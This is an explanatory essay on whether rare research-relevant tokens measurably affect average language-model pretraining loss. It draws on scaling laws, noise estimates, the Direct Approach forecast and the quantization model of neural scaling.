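# Whether Research-Relevant Tokens Measurably Affect Average Pretraining Loss

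## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and other writing. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts each token better from those before it. They track progress by the average prediction error over all tokens. This average falls so regularly as models and datasets grow that some forecasters have used it to estimate when AI will be able to do scientific research.

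Few tokens are part of a new conclusion or the decisive step in a derivation. Most continue a common phrase, repeat a name or close a bracket. A model might therefore become much better at scientific inference while its average pretraining loss hardly changed. Average loss might also fall for years because models got better at predicting everything else.

### Token loss and average loss

At each position, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and 0.01 gives 4.61 nats.

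Take the sentence "Seven plus five equals twelve." and two imaginary models that differ only in whether they can add.

| Token | Probability, cannot add | Token loss | Probability, can add | Token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| plus | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| five | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| equals | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| twelve | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
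| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 2.66 | | 2.17 |

The average loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, is the mean of the token losses. Its exponential is the perplexity, which in this example is about 14 for the model that cannot add and 9 for the one that can. In practice, developers compute the average loss on a validation set, which is text they kept out of training.

Learning to add lowered the average loss by as much as 0.48 nats only because "twelve" is one token in six. In a large body of text, the same gain would be averaged over millions of tokens that addition doesn't help predict. Arithmetic also cannot help with "Seven", the token with the highest loss in the table, because nothing before it determines how the sentence will start.

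### Reducible and irreducible loss

Average loss has two parts. Write *P* for the true distribution of the next token given the preceding text, and *Q* for the model's distribution. Then, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the following identity holds exactly:

average loss = *H*(*P*) + *KL*(*P* ‖ *Q*)

The first term is the entropy of the text, which is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor that knew *P*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using *Q* in place of *P*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) called the two terms irreducible and reducible loss. The split depends on how much preceding text the predictor has, because extra context never raises the entropy (*Deriving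 Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026).

Entropy doesn't depend on how hard the next word is to work out. After "Seven plus five equals", the next word is almost certain, so its entropy is close to zero whether or not a given model can add. The same is true of the last line of a valid derivation, even one that no existing system could complete. Scientific inference from what the text already contains is therefore part of the reducible loss, however hard it is.

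To predict how average loss falls with scale, forecasters mostly use a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the irreducible loss. The term in *N* is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term in *D* is the loss due to limited training. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and obtained *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. They then used their results to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula is often named after it.

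Chinchilla's reducible loss, the part that better models can still remove, depends heavily on the estimate of *E*. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early, and they estimated *E* at 1.82. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.23 nats per token with the original constants, taken to more decimal places, and 0.16 with the revised ones. The total loss is nearly the same under both fits, at 1.92 and 1.97, but the reducible part is almost a third smaller under the revised fit.

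Newer work has not settled the matter. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve the standard procedure returns. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for the same loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widens. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on how a model cuts text into tokens, as the floor for predictions from short contexts. The best model in its comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638. On those figures only about 7 per cent of the best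 model's loss is reducible, but this floor is also an extrapolation.

Another reason for caution about *E* bears on research in particular. Henighan and colleagues could equate the fitted constant with entropy only by assuming that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of the text exactly. If some tokens require reasoning that none of the fitted models had begun to learn, those tokens would add roughly the same amount to every measured loss, and the fit would count that amount as part of *E*. Some of the loss that looks irreducible could therefore come from reasoning that larger models will learn later.

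### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used reducible loss to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did if it were widely deployed. Their method is called the Direct Approach.

It begins with a judge who reads a text token by token and has to decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. Each token shifts the odds a little. For an ideal judge, one who knows both distributions exactly, the average shift per token is the KL divergence, which is to say the reducible loss. The smaller it is, the more text the judge needs. Human judges are slower than the ideal one, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they are slower by a constant factor. The length of text needed is then approximately

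*k* ≈ *s* × *c* / (reducible loss)

where *s* is the human slowdown and *c* depends on the confidence the judge demands (about 1.8 for 90 per cent, starting from even odds).

The next premise is that indistinguishability implies competence. If experts cannot tell a model's whole papers from a scientist's, the model must be able to do the reasoning that such papers contain, because experts would notice any defect. The scaling law then gives the training compute at which reducible loss is low enough for indistinguishability. This is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence, since a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, just as a program can play Go superbly while playing nothing like a human.

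Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool from the research group where both men worked, based *k* on the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, with a range of 2,000 to 222,000. Its median estimate for the slowdown was 53. With *k* at 5,600 tokens and a slowdown of 53, the formula requires a reducible loss of about 0.017 nats per token, roughly a tenth of Chinchilla's. The two published estimates of *E* differ by 0.12 nats, seven times that required loss. With its default settings, which also projected investment, hardware and better algorithms, the tool gave a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030.

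Barnett and Besiroglu, who invented the method, called their estimate highly speculative and noted that nobody had yet tested the method empirically. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post introducing the idea, Barnett wrote that the method would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he thought the existing alternatives were probably worse. He listed its "somewhat dubious interpretation" of cross-entropy loss among its faults, and doubted that loss alone could reveal much about a model's abilities. His central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 floating-point operations of training compute with 2022 algorithms. Even the low end is more than a million times what Chinchilla used, so the scaling law has to hold far outside the range of its data. Epoch AI added that the tool's output was not its authors' all-things-considered view.

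Two of the admitted weaknesses matter most here, and one is the choice of text. Chinchilla's training mix was 45 per cent general web pages and 30 per cent books, with the rest from a second web collection, news, code and Wikipedia. It had no separate collection of scientific papers, so the law describes average loss on text that is mostly not science and does not give the loss on scientific papers.

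The formula for *k* also uses only the mean divergence. A mean of 0.017 nats could come from slight differences of style on every token, or from large gaps on the few tokens that are crucial to an argument. The formula gives the same *k* in both cases, yet a scientist would surely catch the faulty arguments sooner than the slight oddities of style. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a version of this problem in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. He wrote that one of the method's approximations fails if a model's output is nearly always convincing but occasionally contains a clear giveaway, such as a badly drawn hand in a generated picture. He also wondered whether texts with novel discoveries fit the assumption that language is ergodic, which roughly means that a long enough sample displays all its regularities.

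### Research-relevant tokens

A research-relevant token is one whose prediction improves when the predictor can do the scientific reasoning behind it. The invented results paragraph below contains some. Bold marks tokens that follow from reasoning, italics mark reported outcomes that nobody could have derived from the text, and the rest is boilerplate or connecting prose. In the example, "first-order" describes a process in which the same fraction of what is left decays in every equal stretch of time.

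At room temperature, half of the compound decayed in the first two hours. If the decay were first-order, 12.5 per cent should remain after six hours. We measured 19 per cent, so the decay is not first-order.

Any competent model of English can predict most of "In this section we report" without knowing chemistry. The preceding words also determine the figure 12.5, but a reader has to calculate it. Six hours is three half-lives, and halving a quantity three times leaves 12.5 per cent of it. The word "not" follows from comparing 19 with 12.5.

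The loss on the measured 19 is mostly irreducible, because the number came from the laboratory and cannot be deduced from the earlier sentences. But a chemist who knows how such compounds behave might narrow the plausible results from a hundred equally likely whole numbers to ten, which would cut the token's loss from 4.6 nats to an irreducible 2.3. Many tokens in real results sections probably also have both reducible and irreducible loss, which makes them only partly research-relevant.

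Few tokens play a research-relevant role, but those that do can be common words. "Not" is among the most common words in English, and the paragraph's conclusion depends on it. Counting unusual vocabulary would miss it and would pick up misspellings, surnames and catalogue numbers instead. High loss is no better as a marker. A model that could not compare the two percentages might still give "not" a probability of 0.5, since the sentence leaves few options open, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that could compare them might give it a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05 nats. The most important inference in the paragraph would therefore reduce the loss by about 0.64 nats, which is much less than the loss on the random digits of a serial number.

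What a token tests also depends on where it appears in the paper. If the abstract has already stated that the decay is not first-order, a model can predict the later "not" by copying, which tests memory of the context and hardly tests reasoning.

### Direct contribution and indirect tracking

Whether average loss reflects research ability is two questions. The first is how much research-relevant tokens contribute directly to a fall in average loss, which is their share of all tokens multiplied by how far the loss on them falls. In the arithmetic sentence, "twelve" was one sixth of the tokens and its loss fell by 2.89 nats, so it lowered the average by 0.48 nats. For research-relevant tokens in a pretraining corpus, both factors are uncertain, but the share is certainly far smaller than one sixth.

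The other question is whether average loss tracks research ability indirectly. Larger models trained on more data tend to improve at grammar, factual recall and reasoning together. Average loss and research ability could therefore improve together because they share the same causes, even if research-relevant tokens contributed nothing measurable to the average. That might be enough for a forecaster, but the relation would last only as long as the shared causes did. If a laboratory added a lot of text unrelated to science, average loss on the new mix might keep falling while research ability stayed the same.

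Early evidence is mixed on how much the average loss reveals. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, describes cross-entropy loss as smooth and predictable with compute, but a flawed guide to performance on the tasks developers care about. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had flattened out close to its floor, and they concluded that important meaning may lie in the "last few bits". Image classification is very different from scientific writing or research, but the result shows that a nearly flat loss curve doesn't necessarily mean learning is nearly finished.

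## How much a rare kind of token can add to the average

Average loss is a weighted sum, so anyone who knows how common a kind of token is and how far its loss falls can calculate what it adds. Sort every token in a validation set into groups that do not overlap, such as research-relevant tokens, names and punctuation. If the groups make up shares *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on of the tokens, and have mean losses *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on, then

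average loss = *s*₁*L*₁ + *s*₂*L*₂ + *s*₃*L*₃ + …

On a fixed validation set, each group's share of the tokens is the same for every model. The difference in average loss between two models is therefore the sum of the differences in each group's average loss, each multiplied by the group's share. Research-relevant tokens directly contribute one term of that sum.

If one token in 100,000 is research-relevant and a better model lowers the loss on these tokens by 2 nats, the average loss falls by 0.00001 × 2 = 0.00002 nats per token. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.10 to 0.74, for example, lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats.

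Both inputs are assumptions. The share would be right if scientific papers made up 0.2 per cent of a corpus and 28 of the 5,600 tokens in a typical paper were research-relevant. The drop is generous next to the 0.64 nats that the word "not" saved in the decay example. Other assumptions give these direct contributions, in nats per token:

| Share of tokens | Drop of 0.5 nats | Drop of 2 nats | Drop of 5 nats |
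|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.000002 | 0.000005 |

The share of these tokens matters more to the estimate than the drop in loss on them, because the share is more uncertain. Guessing evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and a trained model seldom does worse than that on average, so the drop cannot be many times larger than 2 nats. The share could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, depending on whether one counts only the decisive steps of an argument or every word that is easier to predict if one follows the argument.

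### Reducible loss, compute and random seeds

A drop of 0.00002 nats is about one part in 11,000 of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the original scaling law, and one part in 8,000 under the revised one. It is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the fits. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss with a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is 1,500 times the drop.

A developer could also lower the loss by the same 0.00002 nats by using more training compute, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the developer started from Chinchilla and increased both in the same proportion, it would need about 0.06 per cent more compute under the scaling law's original fit and 0.07 per cent more under the revised one. That is about an hour of a 60-day training run. If research-relevant tokens were as common as 1 in 1,000, the equivalent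 would be 6 or 7 per cent more compute, which a developer would notice.

A training run's final loss also depends slightly on its random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five different seeds. They estimated that the seed alone gave the final losses a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, more than 130 times the drop in the example. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation was 0.0082 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. It was nearly as high when only the starting parameters varied (0.0076) or only the data order (0.0072).

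Some runs agree more closely. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separately sampled pools of a billion tokens each. The standard deviation of the loss across pools ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032 nats, depending on the batch size. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but even the lowest value is ten times the drop.

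Changing the hardware can affect the measured loss more than changing the seed. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) found that evaluating the same model on a different type of graphics processor changed its loss by up to 0.0045 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.012 nats per token, or 600 times the drop.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and seed variation may well be smaller in large ones. Few researchers have checked, because checking means paying for the same training run several times. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes seed variation as too expensive to estimate at large scale. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly every setting, up to 3.1 billion parameters, and notes that this is uncommon at that scale. Its tightest comparison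 could rule out improvements larger than 0.0003 nats, which is still 15 times the drop.

### Detecting the drop

A validation set is only a sample of text, so its average loss differs somewhat from the average over all text of the same kind. The standard error measures how large that difference is likely to be. For *n* independent tokens whose losses have a standard deviation σ, it is

standard error = σ / √*n*

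Halving the standard error takes four times as many tokens. By convention, a difference counts as detected when it is about twice its standard error, so detecting a difference of 0.00002 nats requires a standard error of 0.00001.

Ajroldi and colleagues used a validation set of 838 million tokens, and the standard error of their 50-million-parameter model's loss was 0.00063 nats. Shrinking that to 0.00001 would take about 4,000 times as much text, or 3.3 trillion tokens, which is more than twice what Chinchilla was trained on. They found smaller standard errors for larger models, but 0.00063 is 63 times too large.

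The error is so large partly because tokens in the same document are not independent. A badly scanned legal text is hard to predict from beginning to end, so its thousandth token adds little information beyond the first few hundred. If token losses were independent and had a standard deviation of 2.5 nats (a plausible assumption), 838 million of them would give a standard error of 0.00009. The measured error is seven times that, as if the validation set had held only 16 million independent tokens. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in tests of finished models. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

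Comparing two models on the same tokens helps a great deal. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B as

√(*SE*_A² + *SE*_B² − 2 × *r* × *SE*_A × *SE*_B)

where *r* is the correlation between their scores. Any two good models find a serial number hard and a closing bracket easy, so their token losses rise and fall together and most of the variation cancels. If *r* is 0.98 and the two standard errors are equal, the error of the difference is one seventh of what it would be on separate samples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison in general, because it makes a test more powerful at no cost.

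If the two models' token losses have a correlation of 0.98 and each has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Detecting the drop would then take 2.5 billion independent tokens. Pairing removes the variation in difficulty that both models share, but one model may still be better at code or at Portuguese, so the differences within a document are still dependent. If this dependence tripled the standard error, the test would need nine times as many tokens.

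| Comparison | Tokens needed to detect the drop |
|---|---|
| Average loss on separate samples, with the sampling error of Ajroldi and colleagues | 6.7 trillion for each model |
| Average loss on the same tokens, with dependence tripling the error | 22.5 billion |
| Average loss on the same tokens, all independent | 2.5 billion |
| Loss on labelled research-relevant tokens only | 9 |

For the last row, suppose that an expert has marked which tokens are research-relevant. The drop to detect is then 2 nats instead of 0.00002. Even if the differences between the two models on these tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats, 36 tokens, ideally from 36 different papers, would bring the standard error down to 0.5 nats, a quarter of the drop. If half the marked tokens were mislabelled boilerplate on which the models did equally well, the mean drop would be 1 nat, and 36 tokens would still be enough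 to detect it.

Almost all the noise in the average comes from the 99,999 tokens in every 100,000 that are not research-relevant. If the two models had identical losses on those tokens, about 1.3 million tokens of ordinary text would be enough to detect the drop, because they would include 13 research-relevant ones. In practice, two models differ slightly on nearly every token, so a researcher who detected a fall of 0.00002 nats in the average would have no reason to attribute it to better scientific reasoning.

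More validation text also doesn't reduce the variation in loss between random seeds. Given the seed variation that Ajroldi and colleagues measured, a laboratory would have to train about 140,000 models with a new training method, and as many with the old one, to tell whether the new method, rather than luck, had lowered the average by 0.00002 nats. Seeds presumably also affect the loss on labelled tokens, but if that loss varied by 0.2 nats between runs, a handful of runs would still be enough to detect a drop of 2 nats.

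### The last bits

Two essays written after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, discuss what such small numbers mean. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern describes a model in training as learning easy patterns first and hard ones later. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, each improvement lowers the loss only slightly, even when it removes a glaring mistake.

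Gwern's example of an obvious error is the wrong pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would lose one bit on the choice. The correct sentence is 73 characters long, so perfect understanding of pronouns would save 0.014 bits per character, which Gwern rounds up to "barely <0.02". The saving would be that large only if every sentence contained such a choice. He puts subtler errors, such as a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later, at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. At four characters per token, a ten-thousandth of a bit per character is about 0.0003 nats per token, still 14 times the drop in the worked example.

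From this Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common associations, its remaining errors mostly involve causality, logic and people's intentions. He compares this to human life, where nearly everyone handles everyday actions equally well and a few rare choices make most of the difference. But he also worried that subtle reasoning might need more text than exists to give a strong enough training signal, or that a model might keep absorbing literal facts and never reach abstraction. He concluded from GPT-3 that neither obstacle was fatal.

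In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) agreed that loss would keep falling with scale, that it might fall all the way to the entropy of text, and that a perfect predictor would need a large fraction of all human abilities. But he disputed that models would become smarter fast enough for this to matter. He imagined a case in which most of the important abilities were "locked away in the very last tiny sliver of loss" just above the entropy. The sliver could be so thin that researchers would need vastly larger validation sets to tell it from sampling noise. His notes for an unwritten section compare text to a pancake. A model could achieve nearly all the available reduction in loss by mastering the wide dimensions, while the abilities that matter lay in the thickness, which only an enormous model could resolve.

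He offered the sliver as a possibility in an unfinished draft that he no longer fully endorsed when he published it. His forecast that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning turned out to be wrong, but the scenario doesn't depend on it.

Gwern and nostalgebraist agree that very valuable abilities may account for very little of the loss, and that nobody could predict which abilities a given fall in loss would bring. Gwern said he didn't know what a further 30 per cent reduction from GPT-3's loss would add.

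Gwern's argument and the sliver scenario differ in what they assume about the rest of the loss. Gwern's argument works only if the loss that remains after models learn the easy patterns comes mostly from reasoning. But Chinchilla's reducible loss has room for thousands of contributions the size of the worked example, and rare surnames, half-remembered quotations and the page layouts of obscure websites could fill much of it. The sliver scenario assumes that models learn the important abilities after almost everything else. The group sum supports neither assumption, because a small term can fall early or late in training. The order depends on how models learn, which the next section covers.

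Another of nostalgebraist's arguments counts against his own scenario. Token loss is a convex function of probability, so the same gain in probability lowers the loss more when the probability is low. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers it by 0.69 nats, but going from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it by only 0.02. A model therefore gains most by improving on the tokens it predicts worst, and he expected larger models to get slightly better at everything at once. If so, models would start to learn scientific reasoning well before the last small reduction in loss, though its rarity would still limit how much learning it lowers the average.

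Gwern's use of a human benchmark is also open to question, because a model can evidently reach human-level average loss without human-level reasoning. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) estimated human loss from a guessing game. The estimate used only 120 data points and could be off by about half a bit, but the models' lead over people was much larger than that. Models in 2022 reasoned far worse than people, so they must have gained their lead on tokens that don't depend on reasoning.

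A small drop in loss can also be valuable for a reason unrelated to rare tokens. The newsletter Interconnects points out that errors compound over long tasks. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens and each is right with probability 0.999, the whole answer is right 37 per cent of the time. With a probability of 0.9999 per token, it is right 90 per cent of the time, although the loss per token differs by only 0.0009 nats. The calculation assumes that any wrong token spoils the answer, which is too strict for most prose but reasonable for a proof or a computer program.

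### Dilution

AI labs have probably already trained on most of the scientific papers they can get, so most of the text they add from now on may have little to do with science. One objection to the Direct Approach is that training on that text can lower average loss without improving scientific skill.

Average loss could fall in two ways without the model improving on science. First, the model could improve only on other text. Suppose science makes up 1 per cent of a validation set and a model's loss is 2.00 nats on every kind of text. If a new model's loss is 1.95 on everything except science, where it is still 2.00, the average falls by 0.0495 nats, compared with 0.05 if the model had improved equally on everything. Second, the laboratory could change the validation set. If it adds easy text with a loss of 1.00 nats until this makes up a fifth of the total, the average falls from 2.00 to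 1.80 even though the model hasn't improved. Keeping the validation set fixed prevents the second problem but not the first.

Research-relevant tokens affect the average more when loss is measured on scientific papers alone. If 28 of a paper's 5,600 tokens are research-relevant, a drop of 2 nats on them lowers the paper's average loss by 0.01 nats per token. That is 500 times the contribution in the general corpus, more than half of the 0.017 nats of reducible loss that the Direct Approach requires, and larger than the seed variation in the runs described above. However, loss could also fall on the other 99.5 per cent of tokens, which could improve the paper's average considerably without any gain in reasoning.

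The objection is weaker if skills transfer between kinds of text. Code, mathematics textbooks and detective stories all contain inferences, and a model that learns to follow them may get better at following scientific arguments. Average loss would then track research ability indirectly. But the average can't show whether a particular batch of new text has helped with science.

### Learning from rare tokens

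A model can learn from tokens whose contribution to the average loss is too small for researchers to detect. Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the individual tokens' gradients, so each token's gradient contributes to the adjustment. Training does not need to measure the average loss to do this.

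A token has more effect on the model during training when the model predicted it badly. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token had probability *p*, the slope of the token loss with respect to its score is −(1 − *p*), so training raises the score. The size of the slope is 0.95 for a research-relevant token with a probability of 0.05, but only 0.001 for a closing bracket with a probability of 0.999. The random digits of a serial number also produce large slopes, but their effects on the model differ in direction each time and largely cancel out, whereas the effects of a pattern that the model can learn add up. Even at a share of 1 in 100,000, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would include 14 million research-relevant ones.

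In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) show that rarity slows learning. They use a simple model in which each class of token has its own parameter. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient for each class by that class's frequency π, so with a step size of α, a fraction (1 − απ)^*t* of the original error remains after *t* steps. If α is 1, a class that makes up half the data loses half its error in one step, while a class with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 needs about 69,000 steps to do the same.

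Developers have mostly trained language models with a different method, Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. This largely cancels the effect of token frequency. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, but Adam made progress on every frequency group. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer method, learns rare classes better than Adam does.

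These results are only partly reassuring for research-relevant tokens, because the experiments were on rare words. The "not" in a scientific conclusion is a common word in a rare role. It shares many of its parameters with every ordinary "not", and Adam cannot enlarge its gradient separately.

A model may also lack the capacity to learn a rare skill. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many facts the models remembered. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the data, a 70-million-parameter model remembered almost none of the facts, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise once the share exceeded 30 per cent. Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A model that minimises average loss uses its capacity where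 it lowers the average most, and below a critical share, learning the biographies lowers it less than other uses would. Here a small contribution to the average does mean that the model fails to learn. They found a similar threshold when the model had to calculate the slope of a line.

The critical share falls as models grow, following a power law. But Gu and colleagues worked with shares thousands of times larger than 1 in 100,000, and extrapolating that far would be risky. Biographies also take up an especially large amount of a model's capacity, because it has to store each invented birthday separately. A single rule of inference, by contrast, can help predict millions of tokens. Mathematics, code and everyday argument all supply gradients for it, so a model might learn the rule even if scientific papers were the rarest of the texts that use it.

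## Theories of why rare skills are learned last

The order in which models learn skills matters a great deal to forecasters. If models learn scientific reasoning after nearly everything else, average loss will be almost flat by the time they can do research. If they learn it early, average loss may keep falling for years afterwards for unrelated reasons.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known theory of this order. It proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, such as adding two numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it. In this theory, models learn the most useful quanta first. How often each quantum helps with prediction follows a power law, so a few help constantly and a huge number hardly ever do.

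To get from these assumptions to a formula for loss, number the quanta from the most to the least common. The share of tokens that the *k*th one helps to predict is

*p*ₖ = *k*^−(1 + *a*) / *Z*

where *a* is a positive constant and *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by *d* nats. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still loses *d* nats on every token that depends on a later one, so

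reducible loss = *d* × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ *d* / (*aZ*) × *n*^−*a*

Replacing the sum with an integral gives the approximation. The model learns each quantum all at once, but each one lowers the average loss only slightly and at a different time, so the average loss falls along a smooth power law.

If all quanta use the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size *N*, and the reducible loss falls as *N*^−*a*, like the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each quantum. Later quanta are rarer, so each takes more text to learn than the one before, and the loss falls more slowly with the amount of data *D* than with *N*, as *D*^(−*a*/(1 + *a*)).

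### The millionth skill

Learning the *n*th quantum lowers the average by *d* × *p*ₙ. As a fraction of the reducible loss that remains, this is

(*d* × *n*^−(1 + *a*) / *Z*) ÷ (*d* × *n*^−*a* / (*aZ*)) = *a* / *n*

Both *d* and *Z* cancel, so the fraction depends only on the exponent and the skill's place in the order. With Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34, the model gives these figures:

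| Skill | Tokens that depend on it | Fraction of remaining reducible loss it removes | Share of all reducible loss left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 in 80 | 1 part in 30 | 37% |
| 1,000th | 1 in 37,000 | 1 part in 2,900 | 8% |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 390 million | 1 part in 2.9 million | 0.8% |

If the next skill for Chinchilla to learn had been the millionth, learning it would have lowered the average loss by about 0.00000008 nats per token, roughly 1/250 of the 0.00002-nat drop in the earlier worked example.

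Rare skills can together account for much of the future decline in average loss, even if each one's effect is too small to see. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on real language models. With that value, the millionth skill would remove only one part in 12 million of the remaining loss, but 30 per cent of all the reducible loss would still be left after it.

The model also implies that a rare skill is not necessarily learned last. If the exponent is 0.34, a single skill that matters for one token in 100,000 would be about the 2,000th that a language model learned. If those tokens were instead divided equally among 10,000 specialised skills, such as one for half-lives and another for reaction rates, each skill would be about the two-millionth learned.

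This order depends on how often the training text requires each skill, not on difficulty, so a laboratory can change it by changing the text. Making the millionth skill ten times as common would move it up to about 180,000th place. Repeating the same documents would not have this effect, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which extends the theory to models that train on their data several times. In its version, the number of skills a model learns depends on both its parameter count and the amount of unique data, and further passes add no new rare skills.

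### Tests of the model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task designed to fit its assumptions. Each example contained 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks. A small neural network was trained to predict whether the three bits assigned to that subtask contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with *a* = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the rarest about 1 in 17,000.

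On each subtask, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all the subtasks fell smoothly. But the network learned rare subtasks sooner than the theory predicts. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, a subtask 1,000 times rarer would take 1,000 times as long to learn. The measured relation implies it would take about 270 times as long. As a result, the average loss fell with training steps at an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29.

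For real text, Michaud and colleagues turned to Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The exponent of 0.083 came from the six smaller models, because the seventh and largest did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, plotting the frequency of skills against their rank on logarithmic axes should give a slope of −1.083. To look for skills, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar gradients, reasoning that similar gradients suggest the model uses the same internal mechanism. Many of the groups made sense. For example, one contained numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

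This is weak support, partly because the same grouping method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true value was −1.4. The predicted slope is also in doubt. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the Pythia losses with a term for irreducible loss, which the original fit lacked, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. That would move the predicted slope to roughly −1.15, and the test is too imprecise to distinguish this from the original prediction. The test also covered only tokens that a very small model had already mastered, so it provides little evidence about the rare skills learned last.

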